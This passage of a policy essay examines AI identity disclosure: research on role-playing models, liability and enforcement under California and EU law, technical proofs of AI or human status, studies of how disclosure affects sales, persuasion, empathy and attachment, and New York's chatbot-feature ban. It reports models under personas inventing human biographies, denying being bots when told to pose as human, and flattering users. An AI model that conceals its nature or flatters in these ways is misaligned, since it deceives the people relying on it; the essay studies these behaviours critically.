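Gausen and colleagues want models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks directly about their identity. "Are you human?" is such a question, because nothing can truthfully be both a human and an AI system. "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a maths tutor?" are about roles, which an AI system can perform. The researchers would let an AI companion say yes to the girlfriend question without mentioning AI. But if the user asked, "Wait, just checking, you're still an AI, right?", the companion would have to drop the role and confirm that it is. This allows consensual role play while giving the user a reliable way to check.

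The distinction works well when the user already knows they are dealing with an AI system. It works less well on the dental practice's phone line. Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role, so Jane could say yes. A companion's user would understand this as part of the fiction, but a patient who thinks a human has answered would take it as confirmation. The same goes for "How many cats do you have?", which the researchers also don't count as an identity query. In *RealityTest*, 18% of people's responses were personal questions like these, so a rule that covers only direct questions would miss many attempts to find out. A better rule would also require disclosure when the user has obviously mistaken the system for a human and an answer that is true of the role would reinforce that mistake.

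### Invented careers

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) studied questions that fall into this gap. Diep, a researcher at Google, tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, released by Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and OpenAI between May 2024 and August 2025. Each model answered as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a restaurant owner, a classical musician and a plain assistant, and also with no system prompt. Diep asked each model where its knowledge came from, how it could reason, what its limits were, and how it knew that its account of itself was true, but never whether it was an AI. With 50 conversations for each model in each condition, the study produced 19,200 responses.

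The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of responses when they were given no profession, but in only 36% on average when they were given one. The rate was 60% for the financial advisor, 34% for the restaurant owner, 27% for the musician and 24% for the neurosurgeon. When the opening question asked the neurosurgeon how it had acquired its expertise, the models disclosed that they were AI in only 4% of responses. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

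Disclosure rates differed even more between models, from 74% for DeepSeek-V3 to 3% for the smallest Llama model. Size explained little of this. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B disclosed in 70% of responses and a Mistral model of similar size in 14%. Results from one test don't carry over to another. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate in Diep's audit, but a V3 model was among the lowest in *RealityTest*, which used different questions and roles.

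The results show that a system can answer patients' questions about its training with a false biography without explicitly claiming to be human. They don't show how often models invent careers when an operator gives them only a name and a job, because Diep's prompts encouraged these inventions. The neurosurgeon's prompt gave it 25 years of experience at top medical centres, which a model that follows its instructions will naturally mention.

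When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12%. The effect of Diep's added sentence varied by model, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90. Operators should include a sentence like this one, but they still have to test whether it works with their chosen model and persona.

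### Who is responsible for the lie

Suppose a patient asks Jane, a dental practice's AI receptionist, "Am I speaking to a real person?" and Jane says, "Of course you are." The developer trained the underlying model in a way that lets it lie to maintain a persona. The software company turned the model into a receptionist and sold it without catching the problem. The practice chose Jane's name and manner. Any of the three could have prevented the lie, and each can blame the other two.

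California's BOT Act applies to "any person" who uses a bot to deceive, so it holds the practice responsible, but only if the practice intended to mislead. Gausen and colleagues found that an innocent persona can produce the same denial as a deliberate order to conceal, so a recording of Jane's lie is weak evidence of what the practice intended. The system prompt is much better evidence, but investigators would need the power to obtain it.

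The EU holds the software company responsible, regardless of its intent. Neither law's disclosure duty applies to a company that only supplies the underlying model, although that company has the most control over how the model responds to a persona.

The first version of California's AB 410 placed the duties on the bot itself rather than on any of these businesses, but a bot has no money to pay a fine. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed placing the duties on the person who uses the bot instead, and adding a way to enforce them. An amended text would have let the Attorney General and various local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation.

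A regulator also has to decide how much testing is enough. If Jane discloses 92% of the time, like the best model in *RealityTest*, there is a 43% chance that ten independent test calls will find no failures (0.92¹⁰). Yet if 1,000 patients ask, about 80 won't get a clear answer. Repeating one question ten times would reveal even less, because models tend to respond to the same wording in the same way. A useful inspection would need many wordings and a standard for how many failures are acceptable, which neither the BOT Act nor Article 50(1) provides.

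Open-weight models create a further difficulty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that people with access to a model's code and parameters can easily alter it. A developer could train a model to admit that it is an AI, and someone else could retrain it not to and run the altered model on their own computer. The law can hold that person responsible only if someone finds them.

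Fraudsters can simply tell a commercial model to pose as a human. In an experiment on romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked them plainly whether they were bots. None disclosed that it was an AI in any of 300 answers. A company that runs its own model can at least close the accounts of customers it catches doing this, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

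Although the California committee accepted that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose, it thought that disclosures from everyone else would teach people to be more vigilant. But if every honest business announces its AI receptionist, people may also become less vigilant and assume that a caller who announces nothing is human.

Sensible rules would make each business responsible for what it controls. The developer would have to train its models not to deny being AI merely because they have a persona. The software company would have to build in the announcement and test the finished system. The practice would be liable if it told Jane to lie. None of this would stop a fraudster, but an honest practice would be much less likely to deceive its patients by accident.

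### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have penalised anyone under a law that requires AI systems to disclose what they are. A small local case or a private settlement might have gone unnoticed. The EU's duty is only four months old, so it is too early to expect a fine there, but the BOT Act has been in force for more than seven years.

One likely reason for this is the Act's narrow scope. Another is that it doesn't specify who can enforce it or what relief a court could grant, as Schwartz noted in 2019. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that all the state chatbot laws then in effect carried civil penalties for each violation and that state authorities enforced them. That is hard to reconcile with the BOT Act, which sets no penalty of its own. An official would presumably have to obtain one through another law.

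Newer laws are easier to use. California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets individuals sue, according to the National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the state's Attorney General also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These staff could run the kind of tests needed when an AI system uses a persona.

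State attorneys general have mostly relied on older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a page by The Lyon Firm, which represents consumers, says Kentucky's January 2026 suit against the companion company Character.AI was the first by a state against a chatbot company. The suit concerned deceptive practices, including a failure to disclose risks.

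Several other states investigated Character.AI, some of whose characters presented themselves as doctors and therapists. The states identified "potential" consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By then the company was bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general were asking the court to protect its users' data in any sale.

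These cases show that officials can act against chatbot companies without a disclosure law. They are less informative about AI systems passing as human, because people who open ChatGPT or Character.AI usually know they are using an AI product. The lack of cases under disclosure laws doesn't show that businesses are complying, because a patient who never discovers that Jane is an AI system has no reason to complain.

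### Proving that something is an AI, or that someone is human

Technical remedies could make the law easier to enforce, or protect people it doesn't cover. They differ in what they can prove, who pays for them, and how easy they are to get around.

| Remedy | What it can prove | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to disclose | An admission is good evidence of an AI; a denial proves little | Training and testing by the developer | Operators' instructions can still override it |
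| Label or spoken announcement | The operator says that this is an AI | Very little | A dishonest operator leaves it out |
| Watermark | The content came from a system that adds the mark | Shared standards and detection tools | A missing mark proves nothing |
| Credential for an AI agent | Who vouches for the agent or whom it represents | Issuing, checking and cancelling credentials | An agent can hide its credential and pose as a human |
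| Proof-of-human credential | A human being enrolled | Enrolling huge numbers of people while protecting their privacy | The human can let an AI system use it |

Labels take the least work to add. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its chatbot against Article 50(1) and wrote up the result in about two hours, because the chatbot already had a recognisable name, an AI icon and an introductory message. A company without these features would need longer. But labels are easy to overlook, and Gausen and colleagues found that the notices on Claude and Character.AI were in small print.

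Gausen and colleagues favour training models to disclose that they are AI, because the behaviour would carry over wherever the model is used, including on a phone line with no screen. Developers could reward honest answers about identity, write disclosure into the principles a model learns to follow, or train it to resist prompts that try to suppress disclosure. They could also add a filter that recognises questions about identity and corrects the reply. Developers already use these methods for other safety purposes, but each has problems. A model rewarded for honest answers might learn to insert "As an AI" everywhere and spoil role play, and an attacker might fool or remove a filter.

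A universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", would be a simpler way to make any system identify itself. The researchers reject this idea because users would have to know the phrase, it would work poorly across languages, and attackers would know which response to remove.

Even with good training, users couldn't be sure that a caller who denies being an AI is human. The denial is useful evidence only if AI systems resist instructions to lie. Suppose half the callers on a line are AI systems, and humans always truthfully say that they are human. If the AI systems disclose what they are 92% of the time when asked, a caller who doesn't disclose has about a 7% chance of being an AI. If their operators have told them to conceal it and they disclose only 3% of the time, the chance is 49%, almost the same as before anyone asked.

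Watermarks, hidden marks that only software can detect, can help a platform check large amounts of material or an investigator examine a recording afterwards. They are much less useful to a patient during a call. An audio watermark has to survive compression and format changes, and detecting synthetic speech live is still difficult and expensive. Users would also need to know that a detector exists and how to interpret its result. A fraudster can avoid watermarking by choosing a model that doesn't do it.

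A credential for an AI agent is a digital document that a trusted issuer has signed. If Lena's booking agent sent one to the restaurant's computer, the computer could check the signature and confirm that the agent acts for her. But an agent that claims to be a human customer would not show a credential unless the restaurant required every caller to prove who or what they were.

Labels, watermarks and agent credentials help honest operators show that something is an AI system. A proof-of-human credential is meant to help people prove that they are not AI systems, which those tools don't do. An issuer would check each person once, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning an iris as Worldcoin does, and the person could then show websites a digital token. A carefully designed token need not reveal the holder's name.

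Such a token would prove that a human had enrolled, but not that the same human was typing. A romance fraudster could obtain one honestly, then have a chatbot write the messages. The token would be more useful for limiting how many accounts one fraudster can open. If each person could get only one token, and a dating site allowed one account per token, a fraudster would have to buy or steal other people's tokens to open more accounts there.

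The burden would fall largely on people who have done nothing wrong. Anyone without a passport, or unwilling to have their eyes scanned, might lose access to ordinary services, and a badly designed system would create the surveillance that Schliesser fears. Those risks may be acceptable for a site where mass-produced accounts are the main danger, but they would be excessive for a call to the dentist, where the practice can have Jane announce that it is an AI system.

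## What changes when people know they are talking to a machine

Suppose Jane, the dental practice's AI receptionist, opens every call by saying that it is an AI system. Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that this helps the patient. The announcement corrects a false belief, but the patient may still do exactly what they would have done without it. Researchers have studied whether people who know they are dealing with a machine buy less from it, are harder to persuade, take less comfort in what it tells them, or become less attached to it. They have found effects ranging from very large to undetectable.

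### Buying and cooperating

The largest effect comes from an experiment on sales calls that Luo, Tong and colleagues published in 2019. A financial services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from either a chatbot or human staff. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold about as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

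Whether these customers were better off depends on whether the offer was good. But the result shows why legislators can't rely on businesses to disclose voluntarily, since a company that expects disclosure to eliminate most of its sales has a strong incentive to avoid it. Disclosing later in the call reduced sales less, presumably because customers liked the offer more by then. The EU's rule that people must know by the first interaction prevents companies from delaying disclosure in this way.

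In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found a case in which disclosure left people worse off. Almost 700 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The researchers paired each participant with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. Participants didn't overcome their bias against bots even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

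Both experiments took place before most people had used a capable chatbot. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly to the disclosure, so the drop in sales might be smaller today.

### Changing someone's mind

Harari wanted AI systems to disclose what they are because he feared what disguised bots would do to public debate. Experiments on persuasion suggest that disclosure would help less than he hoped. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

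On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and a true difference of more than about two points is unlikely. Older participants, however, responded less well to messages with the AI label than to those with the human one. The label did change many people's beliefs about the author. Nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it, whereas only 31% of those without a label thought that an AI had written the message.

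A conversation might be different, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, a week before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. They told the bot to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. They varied only what participants saw on the screen around the chat.

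| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI label alone. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Hardly anyone learned from the label that they were talking to an AI, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a patient who mistakes Jane for a woman. Boissin and colleagues came closer to testing that in a 2025 study that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite. They found that conversations were about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to a human or an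 AI.

The participants also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people would hang up on a real call if they learned at the start that a campaign was using a bot. Disclosure may therefore protect people who don't want to be canvassed by a machine, even if it does nothing for those who stay and listen.

Telling people what the bot was trying to do roughly halved its influence. Jane's equivalent would be, "I'm an AI system, and the practice has asked me to recommend whitening." Participants learned about the bot's aim, its method and its orders to hide that aim all at once, so it isn't clear which part of the longer disclosure mattered most. They also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign would therefore have a reason to describe its aims as vaguely as possible, which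 is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

AI labels do affect some judgements. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it. This happened whether a human or an AI had written the headline and whether it was true or false, so the label didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. The label may have mattered here, and not in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, because a headline gives readers little to go on except its source, while a longer message gives them reasons to weigh.

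### Flattery with a warning on it

People also ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, and the advice is often too agreeable. Researchers call this tendency to flatter users and take their side "sycophancy". In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat.

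The table compares each banner with no banner. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05, could be chance | +0.03, could be chance |
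| Warning that it may agree even when the user is wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08, could be chance | +0.06, could be chance |
| The same warning, plus the harm this can do | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09, could be chance | −0.01, could be chance |

The plain AI banner made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but left them about as convinced that they had been right. The results don't rule out a small benefit from the stronger warnings, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. None of the warnings made people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that sycophancy may work through this feeling.

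A warning about a particular reply may work better than a banner that never changes. The real-time warnings in *Safety Nudges* (2026) seemed to make users more sceptical of individual responses without lowering their general trust in chatbots. The paper also recommends giving users something concrete to do about a problem once they notice it, such as another way to reach their goal.

### Feeling understood

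A patient who is terrified of having a tooth out may want sympathy from Jane more than information, and then it matters a good deal whether the patient believes Jane is human. Yin, Jia and Wakslak showed this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), in which people received replies from a human or an AI, sometimes with false labels. The AI's replies generally made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were truthful, human and AI replies made people feel about equally heard.

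*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-generated replies that the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. People found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "my heart aches for you" means much less if the writer feels nothing, while an explanation of why someone is upset can be useful whoever wrote it.

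Participants also valued replies less if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. This matters for Maria, the human receptionist whose emails an AI system drafts. Even if she reviews every draft properly, a patient who guesses that the AI drafted a kind sentence may feel let down.

In the first study of a 2024 paper, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. They rated the advice labelled "AI" as less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) than the advice labelled "human". They rated the advice labelled "human with AI" no better than the advice labelled "AI". They found all three equally easy to understand.

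Knowing that a reply came from an AI doesn't always make people prefer a human's. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 people judge replies to other people's troubles. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written them. But people can rate an AI's empathy higher and still choose a human's for themselves. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, from January 2026, found this, and Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement.

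These findings can support either side of the argument about disclosure. A frightened patient may lose some comfort on learning that Jane is a machine, even though Jane's words are no worse than before. But the extra comfort depended on a mistake, and many people would rather have a human if they could choose. Disclosure gives the patient that choice by letting them ask for Maria instead.

### Attachment without a false belief

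Users of companion apps usually know they are talking to a machine, and many become attached anyway. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably by teenagers. Users described comfort and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. Some felt guilt, a sense of obligation, or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

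The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so they can't tell how common these experiences are. They also couldn't verify anyone's age. But the posts show that someone can grieve for a companion without being confused about what it is. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society reaches a similar conclusion in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026), based on more than a year of research into people who use chatbots for emotional support. Participants generally knew they weren't talking to a human, and found the chatbot a private place to talk about shame, grief or relationship worries.

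Namvarpour and colleagues explain how this can happen. A companion replies to what the user has just said, remembers earlier conversations, and seems like a recognisable character. If a companion called Jane asks on Tuesday how Monday's exam went, the user has an attentive listener and a shared history, and Jane need not be human to provide either. When a company changes the model or the service goes down, users can feel that something is happening to a relationship.

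Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that there is a mind behind fluent language, which they compare to seeing a face in a cloud. The comparison helps explain why a notice that people are talking to a machine may achieve so little. Someone who sees a face in a cloud already knows it is a cloud, and being told so doesn't make the face disappear.

Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and the evidence on how companion chatbots affect people is mixed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks and found no significant overall difference in their social lives. People who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it affected their relationships more. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*,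 describes a much larger experiment, with over 12,000 French adults, which found that four weeks of chatbot use may leave people lonelier, even if they enjoy the conversations.

### The dispute over reminders

Some legislators have responded to people's attachment to chatbots by requiring repeated reminders that the chatbot is a machine. New York requires these reminders at least every three hours. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may be useless or even harmful.

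The first argument against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is that most of them already know. Interviewed in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo pointed to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to companions they knew weren't human. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but people can know something without having it in mind when they're talking to a chatbot late at night. A well-timed reminder might still weaken an attachment that knowledge alone didn't prevent.

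They also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them at work, and confiding brings people closer, so a reminder might encourage users to reveal more. This is more speculative, and there is some evidence against it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people shared more personal information, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was human. This suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine would make them confide less. But participants in the experiment were told different things about who they were talking to, whereas a reminder only repeats what a companion chatbot's user already knows.

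The most serious worry is that reminders could distress people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying that a reminder could leave an isolated person "feel even more alone". Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies and uses chatbots, told The State News in *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) that reminders would make him feel miserable by repeating something he already knew. The researchers fear that, in extreme cases, a reminder that a companion doesn't exist in this reality might contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite the final message of a young person who expressed a wish to join a chatbot in its world and died by suicide. The message is a reason to test reminders carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder has ever caused a suicide.

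Supporters of reminders are mostly thinking of children. In 2025 the American Psychological Association recommended regular reminders for young users. According to the Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, its reasoning was that adolescents are less likely to question a chatbot's accuracy and intentions, and that time with a chatbot may displace real relationships. An analysis of California's companion chatbot bill, published by the California Legislature, adds that companions "may blur the line between simulation and reality". The same could happen to an adult who, over months of use, loses sight of what Jane is.

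Oduro accepts that telling people a chatbot isn't human is not the most effective protection, because most of them already know. But she wants regular notices that also cover the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, and she would require them during emotionally heavy exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think those may be the worst moments to remind people that the companion isn't human, and want research into when to pause reminders.

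A trial could settle much of this disagreement, but apparently no published trial has given companion users periodic reminders over several weeks and measured their attachment and distress. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner in a single conversation with a chatbot that wasn't a companion. A better trial would compare no reminders, a bare "I am not human" and Oduro's fuller notice, vary the timing, and have support ready for anyone in distress. The French experiment shows that researchers can follow thousands of people for a month. Until someone runs such a trial, both the legislators who require reminders for lonely adults and the critics who expect them to do harm are guessing.

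### Where disclosure helps, and what it leaves to other rules

Disclosure is most useful when a person's decision depends on who or what is speaking. A customer might hang up on a sales bot, and a frightened patient might ask for Maria. Even a patient who would have stayed on the line with Jane benefits from knowing what they are agreeing to. The truth can make people worse off, as the cooperation game shows, but that is a weak reason to let businesses deceive them.

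An AI label gives much less protection to someone persuaded by a bot's arguments, who would gain more from knowing who is paying for the bot and what it is meant to achieve. The label does almost nothing for a user who has fallen in love with a companion they already know is software.

Supporters of feature bans can fairly cite these results as evidence that disclosure isn't enough, but they still need separate evidence that the bans would work. Guingrich and Graziano's finding about people who saw Replika as human-like is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how human it seemed. People who badly wanted company might have both seen Replika as more human and been more affected by it.

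A feature ban could also target the wrong features. A rule against claiming emotions would stop Jane from saying "I missed you yesterday", and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the value of a statement depends most on who makes it when it claims shared feeling. But Jane could still say "You were right to be angry with your sister", which doesn't claim that Jane is human, express an emotion of Jane's or use the word "I". That statement is closer to what influenced people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

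Huang and colleagues' design code for chatbots has one rule against expressing emotions and separate rules against flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company. In their tests, which used messages likely to provoke such behaviour, models broke the rule on flattery in 54% of the relevant checks and the rule on replacing human company in 63%. Researchers could test which of these rules would reduce dependence by giving people versions of the same AI companion with and without each behaviour, telling them it is an AI, and comparing how they are doing some months later.

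## Laws that forbid human-like behaviour

New York's S9051B bans companies from offering children in the state chatbots that flatter them or claim to have emotions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The ban covers statements such as "I missed you", even if the child knows that the chatbot is software. The law applies to most general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, but would probably exempt a dental practice's chatbot receptionist if it could discuss only the practice's business.

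Suppose instead that Jane is the persona of a general-purpose assistant. Ben, who is 14, started using it for homework and now talks to it most evenings about his friends. The bill's supporters had children like Ben in mind. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that helped develop the bill, argues in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that children who move from schoolwork to personal topics are more likely to take a chatbot's answers as advice from a trusted friend.

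### The clauses on seeming human

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Seven of them cover human-like behaviour. Four have little to do with seeming human: promoting self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and producing sexually explicit material. The remaining category covers any features the attorney general adds by regulation.

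Jane may not suggest that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". This rule forbids impersonating a human, as in "I'm a real girl from Albany", but it also forbids claiming human emotions while disclosing that it is an AI, as in "I'm an AI, and I've been sad all day".

Jane also may not state or imply that it has a personal relationship, a professional relationship or "an authority figure role" with Ben. The clause rules out some statements that may be true. Gausen and colleagues would let an AI system say that it is a maths tutor, because software can perform that role. In New York, saying "I'm your maths tutor" seems to count as claiming a professional relationship.

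The clause on opinions covers anything "framed as" Jane's personal opinions or emotional appeals, such as "Please don't go yet." It applies even if Ben asks Jane what it thinks. However, it restricts the form of a judgement more than the content. "Your second paragraph repeats the first" is as critical as "I don't like your second paragraph", but only the second presents the criticism as Jane's own view.

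The Act forbids Jane to engage in "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. "You were right to be angry with your sister" would be sycophantic if Jane said it only because Ben wanted to hear it, but it could also be a fair judgement. An investigator could test this by describing the same quarrel to Jane from the sister's side. If Jane then sided with the sister, the answer to Ben would look much more like sycophancy.

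Jane also may not ask unprompted questions about Ben's emotions. If he writes that he is miserable, Jane may respond to that, but it may not open the next day's conversation with "Are you feeling any better?" The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group opposing an earlier version, warned that similar wording would cover "How can I help you today?" That seems wrong, because the question isn't about emotions. The memo also gives a much better example, a mental health tool that asks "How are you feeling?"

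The clause on memory stops Jane from using information about Ben's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it obtained the information more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The clause restricts using this information but not storing it, although Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a child's health, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It also leaves "session" undefined, so it is unclear whether Ben starts a new one by closing the app.

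The restriction could endanger a child. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what it learned the day before to warn the child. It could still say that the bar contains peanuts, but an exception for urgent health information would have been better.

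Finally, Jane may not deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The clause presupposes that chatbots aren't sentient, as the Missouri and Ohio bills would declare. An output counts as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so nobody has to show that Ben himself believed it. The EU's exception applies when the AI would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed and careful, whereas New York's rule also protects a child who is neither.

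### Five sentences

The table applies these clauses to five things Jane might say to Ben on a Thursday evening.

| What Jane says | Does the law forbid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I missed you yesterday." | Clearly yes | It claims a human emotion and implies a personal relationship |
| "On Monday you told me you were scared of the exam. Are you still?" | Clearly yes | It raises Ben's feelings unprompted and uses something personal from an earlier session |
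| "I think you did a great job on that answer." | Uncertain | It may be a personal opinion, and it may be flattery |
| "Nobody knows for certain whether AI systems feel anything." | Uncertain | It may mislead a child about Jane's "non-sentient nature" |
| "I found three spelling mistakes in your essay." | Clearly no | It reports a fact and claims no feeling, opinion or relationship |

The Business Council gives the sentence about doing a great job as an example of what an AI tutor might say. If Ben's answer was good, the praise isn't flattery in the ordinary sense. The clause on opinions is a greater risk, because people normally use "I think" to present a view as their own. An operator could reply that marking homework against a correct answer is an assessment and not a *personal* opinion, and the Act doesn't specify which reading is right.

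A cautious tutor could avoid the problem by saying, "That answer is correct, and your working is easy to follow," which would give Ben the same information. But CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, fears the loss of special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. The objection has some merit, since some children probably do work harder for a tutor that seems pleased with them, but most tutoring could still work with the change in wording.

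Jane's statement that nobody knows whether AI has feelings is harder to replace. It is scientifically accurate, and it lets Jane answer a question about feelings without claiming to have any. But a credulous child could take it as a hint that Jane might be sad when he logs off. If a court considered that deceptive, the operator's safest option would be to have Jane deny having feelings, which goes beyond the evidence. Legislators could have avoided this by expressly allowing statements of scientific uncertainty.

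Brinsa reports another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The Forum asks whether this is encouragement or flattery. A court might never need to decide which it is, because pride is a human emotion and the sentence suggests that the chatbot feels it.

### Penalties for a stray sentence

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A court may order an operator to stop, pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. It may also impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

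The Act doesn't define a violation. Forty forbidden sentences could cost an operator $1 million if each one counts as a violation, but no more than $25,000 if the badly designed feature that produced them counts as a single violation.

It is also unclear whether a single slip violates the Act, which forbids "design features" that produce the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction. An operator could argue that one unexpected "I missed you" from a system trained never to say it is a malfunction, not a design feature. The attorney general could answer that "at any point" covers even a single output. Brinsa advises companies not to assume that a chatbot is safe under the Act because it usually avoids such outputs, and contrasts the Act with California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, which generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour.

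The difference matters because operators can't fully control what their models say. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models often flattered users. An operator that reduced flattery to one reply in a thousand would still produce many forbidden replies a day if it had enough young users. A sensible regulator would consider how often a system broke the rules and what the operator had done about it, but the Act doesn't require that.

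### Why adults get the restricted version too

Ben's aunt Ruth, who is 52, uses the same assistant, Jane. Because Ruth has never proved her age to the company, from 1 January Jane is not allowed to tell her that it missed her, or to use what she said last week about her divorce.

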